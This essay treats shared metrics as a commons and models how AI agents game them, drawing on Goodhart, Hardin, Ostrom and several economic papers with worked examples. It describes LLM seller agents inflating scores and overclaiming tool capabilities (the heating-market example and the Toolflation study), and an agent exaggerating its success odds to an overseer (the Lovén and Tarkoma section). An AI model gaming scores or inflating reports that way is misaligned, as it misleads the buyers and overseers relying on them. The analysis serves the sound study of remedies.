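# Shared Metrics as a Commons: Individual Gaming and Collective Remedies among AI Agents

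## What it means to treat a metric as a commons

A metric is a published number that people or programs use to compare, choose or reward agents, such as a credit rating, a school's exam average or a seller's star score. Metrics save their users from having to investigate every candidate, and competition among many parties can hardly run without them. But they also give those being compared a reason to improve the number instead of what it stands for. When many agents share one metric, the damage from this spreads to all of them, much as one herder's extra cattle thin the grass for every herd on a pasture. Economists and political scientists have studied commons such as shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation channels for decades, and they know a fair amount about what ruins or sustains them. It is less clear how much of this knowledge applies to metrics among AI agents.

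In a hypothetical online market, a hundred companies sell heating repairs. Each customer leaves the choice of seller to an LLM agent, a program that uses a large language model to act on its own. All these agents rely on the same "customer benefit" score from 0 to 100, which the marketplace computes from short questionnaires. One seller also has an LLM agent, which it has told to win more orders. This agent discovers that customers answer more warmly if they get the questionnaire within an hour of the visit, before the boiler has had time to fail again, so it changes the timing. The seller's score rises from 71 to 83 and it gets more orders, though its repairs are no better. A few months later, other sellers' agents have found the same trick or a better one, and buyers can no longer tell whether a seller with a score of 83 does good repairs or just sends its questionnaires early.

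The score in this market is a welfare proxy, a metric that stands in for how well people fare because nobody can measure welfare directly. Its readers are the people and programs that use it to make decisions, and rated agents are those whose own scores are at stake. Its informativeness is how much readers can learn from it about the underlying quality. A convenient measure of informativeness is the share of the variation in quality that the score explains. If scores explain 60 per cent of the variation in real benefit between sellers, informativeness is 0.6.

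Gaming means spending effort to raise one's score without raising the quality that the score stands for. It need not involve a lie. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model rewrites a product's description to appeal to a buying agent, under an instruction not to invent features. The product stays the same, so any sales it gains come from the wording, though every word may be true. (A clearer description can also help a buyer choose well, so the line is not always sharp.)

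Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Three of them can occur without any gaming by the agents being measured. Selecting the top scorers on an imperfect metric also selects for luck. A relationship between the metric and the goal that held in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. The person in charge may also break that relationship by intervening in the system. In the fourth mechanism, called adversarial, other agents pursuing their own goals cause the relationship to collapse. The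 distinction matters because an agreement among sellers might restrain gaming but cannot remove luck from a score.

Researchers have built something close to the invented heating market. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set up two small markets from real data-retrieval tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and ran every tool in advance to find out which of 360 questions each could answer. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description, in at most 300 characters, and was told only to get the tool selected more often. Buying agents saw only the descriptions. With all five models tested as sellers, the agents claimed more and more, including data that their tools mostly failed to return. Buyers did about as well as before with four of the models, but with the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until buyers could no longer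 tell the tools apart and chose by position in the list. The buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89 per cent to about 30, where a random choice would have scored 28. A description is text rather than a number, so this is not quite a gamed metric, but the sellers used up the buyers' ability to learn anything from descriptions, which no single seller owned.

### Who uses a score up

Economists classify goods by whether people can be kept from using them at a reasonable cost, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is easy to withhold and is gone once eaten. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, gives public radio, scientific knowledge and world peace as examples of public goods, which people can't easily be excluded from and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A common-pool resource, or commons, is just as hard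 to exclude people from, but each user reduces what remains. Fish stocks and forests are the standard examples. Technology can change how hard it is to exclude people. Rangeland, for example, was very expensive to enclose before barbed wire.

For the customer benefit score, the answers to both questions depend on who is using it. A buying agent that looks up a score doesn't change it for the next one, and a thousand agents can look at once. The marketplace publishes the score, so keeping anyone from reading it would take a deliberate step, such as adding a paywall. The score is therefore a public good for readers.

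A seller, by contrast, uses its 83 to persuade buyers, who judge it by what an 83 has meant across all the sellers they have dealt with. Each seller that reaches 83 by timing its questionnaires makes that score weaker evidence of a good repair, for itself and for the ninety-nine others. Cheats are also hard to exclude. The marketplace can remove one, but if it is open to newcomers, the cheat may return under a new name or may already be running a dozen false identities, which computer scientists call Sybil identities. For rated agents, the score therefore behaves like a commons in which the limited resource is the credibility of a high score. Sellers that do good work probably have the most to lose. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform that Tang and colleagues tested, the most capable tool's share of buyers' choices fell by at least ten percentage points between the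 start and the end.

Gaming reduces a metric's value to readers when it is uneven or hidden from them, as most gaming is in practice. If every seller instead inflated its score by exactly ten points and every reader knew it, readers could subtract ten and lose nothing.

Dietz and colleagues find two problems wherever people share a commons: overuse and free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Free-riding affects scores too, because somebody has to audit the questionnaires, report the cheats and compare scores with later breakdowns. Every honest seller benefits from that work but would rather leave it to the others.

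### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the pessimistic view of such situations famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He describes a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman receives all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and the other herdsmen do the same. Hardin concludes that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

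The same arithmetic applies to the heating market. Suppose that gaming the score earns a seller 1 unit of extra profit and damages the score's credibility by 3 units, spread evenly over the hundred sellers. A seller who games the score bears 0.03 units of that damage and comes out 0.97 units ahead, whatever the others do. If all hundred therefore game it, each gains 1 unit but bears 3 units of damage, and ends up 2 units worse off than if nobody had.

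Hardin also discussed pollution, which fits metrics better than his pasture does because the harm comes from what people put into the commons, such as sewage, fumes or even ugly advertising signs, rather than from what they take out. A seller that times its questionnaires likewise adds something misleading to the score and removes nothing from it. This difference affects the choice of remedy. Hardin thought that private property could save a pasture, since each owner then suffers the damage from overgrazing, but that air and water "cannot readily be fenced" and need laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. The credibility of a shared score can't be divided among sellers either. By Hardin's reasoning that leaves "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which for a metric means sanctions, the penalties that somebody imposes on an agent for breaking a rule, such as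 a fine, a struck-out score or exclusion. Dietz and colleagues note, however, that researchers have studied the dumping of pollutants into a commons much less thoroughly than the taking of fish or timber out of one, so the better-studied problem is the one that fits metrics less well.

Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated agents who compete on a proxy while also feeling some pull towards the real goal, and found that the distortion levels off. The level depends on how much incorruptible information about the goal the proxy captures, and on how strongly the agents want to do the job well for its own sake. The tool markets fit this picture at least loosely. Under the same instruction, the number of claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence varied about tenfold between models.

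The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the most influential reply to Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Hardin had described a pasture without rules, a condition later writers call open access, and had treated it as normal for anything that people share. Ostrom and others with first-hand knowledge reported that the users of many shared pastures, forests and fishing grounds had agreed on who could take how much, when and where. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries. Ostrom called this self-governance, meaning that the users of a resource make, monitor and enforce the rules themselves. Fishers who share a bay can talk to each other, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom's colleague Edella Schlager reviewed case studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a given place and how, while 11 had no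 organisation at all.

Outside control also had a poor record. Dietz and colleagues recount how many governments, particularly in developing countries, took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries in the 1960s and 1970s and outlawed the local arrangements, but then lacked the staff to monitor these resources. This sometimes led to the unrestricted use that the takeover was supposed to prevent.

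Hardin's argument still holds in the special case where users are strangers, cannot communicate and meet only once. A market of anonymous seller agents may come close to that. The sellers in the tool markets started each round with no memory of the last and could not talk to each other, though they could read one another's descriptions.

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that successful communities had in common and gave up, because the rules varied too much from place to place. What the lasting institutions did share were eight broader features, which she called design principles. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds on the same eight in classifying the ways in which groups might govern AI collectively. In plain words, and with a translation for a shared score, they are:

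| Principle | In a fishery or pasture | For a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. | A register lists the sellers that the score covers, and no party can enter under several names. |
| 2. Rules that fit | Limits suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more. | The formula suits the trade, and sellers who gain most from the score pay most towards the audits. |
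| 3. A say for those affected | Most users can take part in changing the rules. | Rated agents help to revise the formula. |
| 4. Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and each other. | Auditors look for gaming and also check that the score still tracks real benefit. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first offence costs little and repeated offences cost more. | A warning comes first, then a struck-out score, then exclusion. |
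| 6. Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | Users have a local place to take a quarrel. | A seller under accusation gets a prompt hearing. |
| 7. Freedom to organise | The government respects the users' right to make rules. | The marketplace's owner and the regulators accept rules that sellers draw up. |
| 8. Nested layers | Local groups work inside larger bodies. | Each trade looks after its own score under standards for the whole market. |

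The principles have held up reasonably well. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than a hundred studies of shared resources in 2009, and about two-thirds supported the claim that lasting systems show most of the eight features and failed ones do not. This is a correlation found among fishers, irrigators and herders. Ostrom never meant the list as a recipe, and later suggested that "best practices" might be a better name.

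### Where a score is unlike a pasture

Unlike an exhausted pasture, a metric that has stopped working can be given a new formula by its owner. The h-index is an example. It ranks scientists by the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each, and universities use it in hiring and promotion. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compared it with scientific awards for a thousand highly cited physicists. The rank correlation between the two stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, but fell to 0.00 by 2019. Papers with very long author lists had become common, and every author gets full credit for every citation. This need not be gaming, since large experiments need many people, and the decline remained strong even when scientists who averaged more than a hundred coauthors per paper were excluded.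 Splitting each citation among a paper's authors repaired most of the damage. Across the four fields in the study, the split version had an average correlation with awards of 0.32 in 2019, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary h-index.

Designers can also make a metric harder to game. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses keeping the formula secret, choosing among measures at random, combining several of them, and settling on the measure only after the fact. Each method has drawbacks. For example, a tenure candidate who does not know which measures will count cannot easily distort them, but may reasonably call the process unfair. Still, these options, which fishing villages never had, weaken the case for collective restraint. If a marketplace can easily replace a degraded score, sellers have less need to protect the old one.

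Replacement only helps, though, if somebody notices that the score has stopped working. Any herder can see the bare ground left by overgrazing, but a gamed score looks healthy, and in the heating market it even goes up. Braganza argues that the damage stays hidden as long as the proxy remains the main way to judge how the system is doing. The h-index was still used in hiring while its link to awards in physics fell to nothing, and only a comparison with an outside measure showed the loss. Tang and colleagues could see buyers' success collapse only because they had run every tool beforehand. Ostrom's fourth principle, monitoring, is therefore much harder to satisfy for a welfare proxy than for a fishery. People use the proxy because they have no direct measure of welfare, so an auditor has no such measure to check it against.

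The people who made the rules in Ostrom's villages also lived off the resource. In the heating market, the sellers would make the rules, but the customers are the ones who need their houses heated. Their interests partly overlap, and Manheim holds that gaming can easily hurt a metric's participants as much as its designers. But the sellers might also agree to drop from the questionnaire a question that embarrasses all of them, such as whether the boiler still works a month later. They could follow all eight principles, including registering every member, punishing violators by degrees and settling disputes quickly, and still leave the customers worse off.

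## Theory: how gaming drains information from a shared score

Hardin's arithmetic depends on the assumption that a seller who games the score damages its credibility. Even buyers who know the common tricks often can't correct for them by marking every score down. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) attribute this to some agents being better at gaming than others.

In this model, each rated agent has a natural action, which is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can go beyond that. For a heating company, the natural action is the score its repairs would earn without any tricks, so it can stand for quality. Buyers see only the final score. An 83 may belong to a company with good repairs, or to one with mediocre repairs and an agent that is good at gaming. When a high score becomes worth more money, agents with more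 gaming ability raise their scores more than the rest, so gaming ability accounts for more of the difference in scores. Higher stakes therefore make the score a better measure of gaming ability and a worse measure of quality, as does making the score easier to manipulate.

Gaming would not drain information from the score if all agents were equally good at it, because readers could then subtract the uniform inflation, as Ball (2019) shows in *Scoring Strategic Agents*.

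### The model in numbers

Frankel and Kartik's follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), uses a linear version of the model, simple enough to solve by hand. An agent's score is its quality plus the g points it adds by gaming. Quality and gaming ability are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Adding g points lowers the payoff of an agent of ability a by g²/(2a), so each further point lowers it by more than the last, and a poor gamer loses more than a good one for the same number of points. Readers forecast quality from the score with the straight line that fits best. The slope of that line, b, is how much their forecast rises when a score rises by one point. The stakes, m, are how much an agent's payoff rises when readers' forecast of its quality rises by one.

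One more point on the score is then worth mb to the agent. The cost of the next point is g/a, and the agent stops where the two are equal, at g = mba. Scores therefore have a variance of 1 + m²b², of which 1 comes from quality and m²b² from gaming. The best slope is the covariance of score and quality, which is 1, divided by the variance of the score:

b = 1/(1 + m²b²)

The right-hand side is also the share of the variation in quality that the score explains, so in this example b is both the slope and the informativeness. b appears on both sides because readers and agents react to each other. The more readers rely on the score, the more agents game it, and the less readers should rely on it. At stakes of 2, the two sides are equal when b = 0.5, since 4 × 0.25 = 1 and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. At stakes of 10, they are equal when b = 0.2.

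| Stakes (m) | Informativeness about quality (b) | Share of score differences due to gaming | Points added by an agent of ability 1 | What those points cost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |

Readers' growing distrust limits how much agents inflate their scores. When the stakes rise fivefold, from 2 to 10, agents add only twice as many points because each point moves the forecast less, but they use four times as many resources to add them.

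The case of equal ability also looks worse once costs are counted. Suppose that every agent has an ability of 1 and the stakes are 2. Gaming no longer creates differences, so b is 1 and readers lose nothing. Each agent still adds 2 points at a cost of 2, readers subtract the 2 points, and nobody is better off. An agent that stopped alone would save 2, but readers would go on subtracting, and it would lose 4 from the drop in their forecast. A truce among the agents would save each of them 2 without affecting readers. So agents can have good reason to restrain gaming even when the score still works perfectly for readers.

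### When gaming ability is itself informative

The example treats quality and gaming ability as unrelated. Frankel and Kartik consider a negative correlation plausible for fake reviews, because unscrupulous sellers may also cut corners on the product. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce the informativeness at stakes of 2 from 0.5 to 0.25, while a correlation of +0.5 would raise it to 0.75.

Higher stakes can also make a score more informative, as evidence from Brazil shows. The government created the ENEM, a national exam, in 1998 to report on the performance of high schools. Between 2009 and 2017, the country's selective federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with it, at different times in different states, so similar students took the same exam with either little or a great deal to gain. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compares these students. Where the stakes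 rose, the score gap between private-school and public-school students widened by about 10 per cent, which fits the common complaint that wealthier families buy test preparation. But the correlation between scores and whether students stayed in college and graduated also rose, by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. It rose even among students on the same degree programmes, so the increase was not just a result of high scorers getting into better ones.

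Reyes and colleagues also looked at individual questions and found that private-school students improved on a wide range of skills, most of all on those that tend to predict success in college. Much of their preparation was therefore not gaming in the strict sense, because it built or revealed something that universities want. This doesn't refute the model, which concerns information about the natural action, while universities care about later performance. But the effect of raising the stakes depends on the easiest way to get a higher score. If that is to learn more mathematics, the score may become a better measure. By contrast, a heating company that raises its score by sending questionnaires before the boiler can fail again learns nothing about boilers.

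Informativeness is also an average over all agents, whereas buyers mostly look at the top of the list. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an independent discrepancy and examines how well the two correlate among the highest scorers. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the correlation fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that a few discrepancies are enormous, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative. The paper estimates that even when the overall correlation is 0.9, picking fewer than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. This might happen in a market with a few extraordinarily skilled gamers, where the score could work tolerably overall and still put the wrong sellers first.

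### New readers spoil the score for the old ones

A score is a public good for its readers only while the stakes stay the same. Frankel and Kartik identify an externality in which showing agents' actions to more observers can leave existing observers with worse information.

Suppose that only buyers' agents use the customer benefit score at first, and that the stakes are 2. Banks then start using it to set interest rates for sellers, insurers use it to set premiums, and other marketplaces use it to decide whom to admit, until the stakes reach 10. The score's informativeness for the original buyers falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although they have changed nothing. Readers can thus degrade a score by attaching rewards to it. The banks and insurers do not compensate the buyers for this loss and may not know that they caused it.

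A marketplace may still have reason to admit new readers. Suppose each reader adds 1 to the stakes and the number of readers rises from two to ten. Informativeness summed over all readers rises from 2 × 0.5 = 1 to 10 × 0.2 = 2. The newcomers gain more than the original readers lose, but sellers' spending on gaming quadruples. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how one weighs these effects and on how much the original readers needed an accurate score. A buyer choosing a gas fitter may need it more than an insurer who has other data.

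### Why agents game even when all of them lose

So far the agents have cared only about their own forecasts, but they also benefit from the score's credibility, because buyers who can't trust it may leave the market or pay every agent less. Suppose 100 agents share a metric and each gets a benefit of 10 from it when it is fully informative. The benefit is proportional to informativeness, which for simplicity is now the share of agents who do not game. Gaming gives an agent an extra 2.

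Each additional gamer lowers informativeness by 0.01, which reduces the payoff of each of the hundred agents by 0.1. The gamer still has a net gain of 1.9, so by Hardin's arithmetic every agent games, informativeness falls to zero, and each agent gets 2 instead of 10.

Whether an agent games the score depends on how many agents share it. With four agents, each would bear a quarter of the damage from its own gaming, or 2.5, so self-interest alone would keep it from gaming. With six, it would bear only 1.67 and would game. A few large firms might therefore protect a shared score without any rules, but a market with thousands of seller agents would need some.

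The example is too pessimistic in one respect, since gaming would hardly still yield 2 once nobody believed the score. Suppose instead that a gamer gains 2I, where I is the score's informativeness, and loses 0.5 directly plus 0.1 as its own share of the damage. Gaming stops being worthwhile when I has fallen to about 0.3. By then some 70 agents are gaming and get about 3.1 each, while the other 30 get 3. All of them have lost around 7.

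Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, proves a similar result for a broad class of commons. In the basic version, agents invest at a cost per unit in a resource whose returns fall as total investment grows. With many agents, investment stops only where the return barely covers the average cost. Each agent's profit would be inversely proportional to the number of agents if they cooperated, but without cooperation typical profits fall with the square of that number, an effect already noticeable with 10 to 20 agents. A few agents with unusually low costs, whom Gros calls oligarchs, can still do very well.

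The resting point thus depends on the cost of gaming. If better software lowered that cost from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example, informativeness would fall to about 0.1 before gaming stopped being worthwhile. This is one reason to expect metrics shared by LLM agents to lose more information than those shared by people, who get tired of devising tricks and have to pay consultants for new ones.

### How large a fine has to be

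A fine can remove the incentive to game the metric if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain from gaming, which is 1.9 in the simpler example. If inspectors catch one cheat in five, the fine has to be 1.9/0.2 = 9.5, almost as much as a fully informative metric is worth to an agent. If they catch only one in twenty, it has to be 38. Few groups could collect that much from a member, especially one that can return under a new name.

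A smaller fine would deter nobody in that example, because every agent faces the same temptation at every stage. It does help if the gain from gaming shrinks as the score becomes less informative. A fine of 3, with one cheat in five caught, adds 0.6 to the expected cost of gaming, so informativeness stops falling at about 0.6 instead of 0.3. Keeping the score fully informative would take a fine of about 7.

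Inspectors also fine some honest agents by mistake, which weakens the incentive to be honest. A fine deters gaming only to the extent that gaming raises an agent's chance of being fined. If inspectors fine one gamer in five and one honest agent in twenty, gaming raises that chance by 0.15, so the fine in the simpler example must rise to 1.9/0.15, or about 12.7.

| Honest agents fined by mistake | Fine needed | Expected cost to an honest agent | What remains of its 10 |
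|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 in 20 | 12.7 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 19 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 in 20 | 38 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

Honest agents would still be better off in any row of this table than in a market where everyone games and gets 2. They become worse off only when the rate of mistaken fines passes about 16 per cent, close to the 20 per cent rate at which inspectors catch the guilty. But the arrangement may be hard to sustain politically, because once the fine stops all gaming, every agent that inspectors fine is innocent.

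This bears on Ostrom's principles of graduated sanctions and quick hearings. If hearings clear the innocent, a smaller fine is enough to deter cheating. A mild first penalty limits the harm from a mistake, but it will not by itself outweigh a gain of 1.9 if inspectors catch only one cheat in five. Something else has to make up the difference, such as harsher penalties for repeat offenders or the loss of a reputation that took years to build.

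Someone must also pay for inspections. In the simpler example, deterring one gamer is worth 0.1 to each agent and 10 to the group. An agent acting alone would therefore pay at most 0.1 for an inspection, even though the group should be willing to pay almost 10 for it.

### Scores that are harder to game

If fines are expensive and error-prone, the designers of a metric can try to make gaming less attractive, for example by giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik compare the slope (the weight on the score) that readers reach by repeatedly refitting the data with the slope they would choose if they could commit to it in advance. At stakes of 1, repeated fitting leads to 0.68, but the best commitment is 0.59. At this lower slope, agents game less and the score becomes more informative, so readers fitting the new data would want a slope of 0.74.

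Deliberate underweighting works because setting the slope slightly below its best-fitting value discourages gaming, which improves the data by more than the change worsens the fit. The fit barely worsens because the error curve is flat at its minimum. Applying the same formula to higher stakes gives the following figures, where an error of 1 is what readers would have if they ignored the score.

| Stakes | Slope from repeated fitting | Best slope with commitment | Informativeness, before and after | Readers' error, before and after |
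|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.80 → 0.77 |

The gains from commitment are modest, and proportionally smallest where the stakes are highest. But Frankel and Kartik find that commitment helps enormously when quality and gaming ability are almost perfectly opposed, and that the advice reverses if readers put enough value on gaming ability itself, as an employer looking for persistence might.

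A larger difficulty is that competing readers can't easily follow this advice. If all banks underweight credit scores, the scores become more informative, and any one bank can then outdo its rivals by giving them full weight. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle at the slope from repeated fitting, and suggest that lowering it would take government policy or collusion. Readers thus face much the same dilemma as the rated agents, except that the restraint needed is in using the score rather than in gaming it.

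Ball describes a way around this for scores that combine several features. A credit score, for instance, depends partly on how much of their credit limit consumers have used. Consumers can lower that share by spreading their spending over several cards, without becoming any safer to lend to. In Ball's model, an intermediary sees all the features and publishes only a single score. The best linear formula gives some features too little weight, to discourage agents from distorting them, and others too much, to keep the score correct on average. A feature loses more weight if agents differ more in their ability to distort it. It also loses more if its undistorted level is more informative about quality, presumably because readers would otherwise rely on it most. Lenders would want to undo the adjustment if they saw the separate features, but they can't do so from the score alone.

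The marketplace in the heating example could also combine questionnaires with breakdown records and repeat visits, and show buyers' agents only the total. The formula can be public, unlike the secret formulas that Manheim discusses, as long as readers don't see each seller's separate figures. But the method needs at least two features, so it can't fix a score based on one questionnaire. Buyers also have to accept less detail than the marketplace has, and they may find this hard to tell apart from concealment.

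More accurate measurement can backfire when readers only approve or reject. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study an institution that approves applicants whose test results meet a standard. Applicants can raise their results through effort, and better applicants need less of it. When the test is noisy, many weak applicants don't try, because their effort may well be wasted. A more precise test rewards effort more reliably, so more of them try. The institution adds to this effect, because a precise test lets it lower the standard and still reject applicants who made no effort. Greater precision still benefits the institution up to a point, after which it does harm.

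In one of Si and Zhou's numerical examples, applicants' quality is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and only those above 11 are worth approving. Their formula implies that, as the noise disappears, everyone above roughly 7.8 is approved, so nearly 45 per cent of those approved should have been rejected. They show that the problem vanishes if the institution can commit to a high standard beforehand, and that requiring it to approve a fixed number has much the same effect. A marketplace might therefore do better with a list of its ten best sellers than with a badge whose threshold it keeps adjusting.

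*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) applies related ideas to the oversight of AI agents. An agent reports how likely an action is to succeed and is rewarded for accuracy once the outcome is known. But the report also determines whether the agent may act, which gives it an incentive to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer's best approval rule always creates this incentive, provided that permission is not so valuable that even agents with no real chance of success would lie to get it. The overseer can still sort the agents perfectly by raising the approval threshold to account for the exaggeration.

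Suppose an overseer wants to approve actions that have at least a 60 per cent chance of success. The agent's reward for accuracy falls by the square of its exaggeration, and permission to act is worth 0.04 to it. The agent will exaggerate by up to 0.2, since 0.2² = 0.04, so the overseer sets the bar at 80 per cent. An agent that believes the chance is 60 per cent can report 80 without a net loss. One that believes it is 55 per cent would have to exaggerate by 0.25 and lose 0.0625, which is more than permission is worth, so it does not. The overseer therefore makes the same decisions as it would with truthful reports, despite the exaggeration.

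This works because all agents in the model value permission equally relative to accuracy, so the overseer knows how much each is willing to exaggerate. Readers can subtract equal gaming for the same reason. But among agents from many developers, some will care more about permission or less about their record for accuracy. An agent that values permission at 0.09 would exaggerate by up to 0.3, so it could pass the same bar when its true chance of success is 50 per cent.

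## Theory: when a group can protect a shared reputation, and when it does not want to

Readers and overseers can adjust a formula or raise a threshold, but the rated agents could also try to protect their shared score themselves. Farmers who sell under a region's name face a similar problem, and agricultural economists have worked out when they are likely to protect their shared reputation. Shoppers can't taste an apple before they buy it and usually don't know who grew it, so they judge it by its region's reputation. A grower can therefore sell poor fruit at a price that the neighbours' good fruit has earned.

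### A reputation that many firms draw on

Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, treat such a reputation as a common stock. Their model has N identical firms that sell the same amount. Each firm chooses its own quality, q, and better quality costs more. All firms get the same price, p(R), which depends on the group's reputation R, because buyers cannot trace a product to its maker. Buyers learn about quality only after a delay, so reputation moves gradually towards the group's average quality:

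rate of change of R = k × (average quality − R)

The constant k is how fast buyers learn. At k = 0.5 per year, reputation closes about 39 per cent of the gap in one year. A firm uses up some of the stock when its quality is below the group's reputation and adds to it when its quality is above. In the heating market, R would be the quality buyers have learned to expect from a seller with a score of 83, and q the quality such a seller delivers.

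A firm that improves its quality by one point pays the whole cost but raises the average by only 1/N of a point. It also discounts future profits at a rate of r per year. Winfree and McCluskey derive that quality and reputation come to rest where

p′(R) = (1 + rN/k) c′(q)

Here p′(R) is the increase in price from one more point of reputation, and c′(q) is the cost of one more point of quality. If the price is 10R and the cost is q²/2, then p′ is 10 and c′ is q. With r = 0.05 and k = 0.5, the condition becomes q = 10/(1 + 0.1N). Quality is 9.1 with one firm, 5 with ten and 0.9 with a hundred. A group that acted as one would choose the same quality as the single firm, which shares the benefit of its quality with nobody else.

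One step in the derivation is doubtful. Each firm has to predict how its rivals will respond when the group's reputation changes. At the resting point, rivals' quality equals reputation, and Winfree and McCluskey infer from this that rivals raise their quality by one point for each one-point rise in reputation, a slope of 1. But the equality holds only at the resting point. If rivals always deliver a quality of 5, their quality equals reputation when reputation is 5, but the slope is zero because their quality never changes. A slope of 1 would also mean that reputation would not tend to return to its resting point after a small shock, because quality would change by the same amount.

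Leaving the slope open, as s, turns the condition into

p′(R) = [N(1 + r/k) − (N − 1)s] c′(q)

With s = 1, this is the published formula. With s = 0, firms take their rivals' quality as fixed and the condition becomes p′ = N(1 + r/k)c′. Winfree and McCluskey later use this condition for a firm that cheats while the others hold steady. In the numerical example, predicting fixed quality is consistent because a point of reputation is always worth 10, so a firm whose rivals never vary their quality has no reason to vary its own.

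| Firms | Quality if rivals follow reputation (s = 1) | Yearly profit of each | Quality if rivals' quality is fixed (s = 0) | Yearly profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 49.6 | 9.1 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 37.5 | 0.91 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 8.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Both versions show an effect in the same direction, but it is much stronger in the one with fixed rivals. When the slope is positive, a firm that lowers the group's reputation also causes its rivals to lower their quality, which acts as a mild automatic punishment. Without that reaction, the firm is deterred only by its own small share of the damage.

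Faster feedback helps much more in one version than in the other. Suppose buyers learn ten times as fast, as they might if a marketplace updated its scores every day. With a hundred firms, quality rises from 0.9 to 5 if rivals follow reputation, but only from 0.091 to 0.099 if their quality is fixed. In the fixed case, faster learning brings the rewards of quality sooner, but each firm still gets only a hundredth of them.

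Quality also depends on how patient the firms are. If ten firms discount the future at 50 per cent a year instead of 5, quality falls from 5 to 0.9 in the published version and from 0.9 to 0.5 in the other. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar result for fisheries and other renewable stocks: users who act independently do not always exhaust a stock, but they do if they are impatient enough. An LLM agent instructed to maximise this month's orders would be very impatient in this sense.

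### Minimum standards and quality wars

The simplest remedy in the model is a minimum standard. The group forbids any quality below 9.1, the level a single owner would choose. Every firm would like to go lower, so every firm delivers exactly the minimum, and each of the ten earns 49.6 a year instead of 37.5 or 8.7. Buyers can't trace a bad product to its producer, so somebody has to inspect products before they leave the producer.

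Each firm would be tempted to cheat. If one of the ten cuts its quality to 0.9 while the others stay at 9.1, the group's reputation falls gradually, and only to 8.3. The cheat's profit rises from about 50 to 82 a year, and each other firm's profit falls to 41. The fine needed to prevent this depends on the inspectors' success rate in the same way as a fine for gaming does.

A marketplace can also damage quality through its fees. Winfree and McCluskey (2020), in *Collective Reputation and Quality in Online Platforms*, conclude that fees which rise with the price worsen firms' incentives, while fixed fees do not affect quality but increase market power. In the example above, a 20 per cent commission would reduce the price firms receive to 8R and lower their quality by a fifth.

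Where a standard is politically impossible, Winfree and McCluskey suggest a trigger strategy, a threat to stop cooperating if any firm cheats. All firms start at the high quality. If the group's reputation falls below the level that this quality should support, the other firms drop to the low, uncooperative quality for a set time and then return. The threat works if a cheating firm would lose more during and after the punishment than it gained beforehand. It can be powerful. If the other nine firms would drop permanently to a quality of 0.9, a firm that expected to be caught within ten years would lose by cheating.

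This punishment does further harm because it repeats the offence. Petrol sellers can raise their prices the day after a price war ends, but after a quality war buyers remember the bad products. If reputation has fallen from 9.1 to 5, three years of top quality restore it only to about 8.2. At the start of the recovery, each firm spends 41 a year on quality and gets a price of only 50. The punishment also harms readers, who did nothing wrong. If a hundred heating companies responded to one seller's early questionnaires by sending theirs early too, they would complete the damage that seller had begun.

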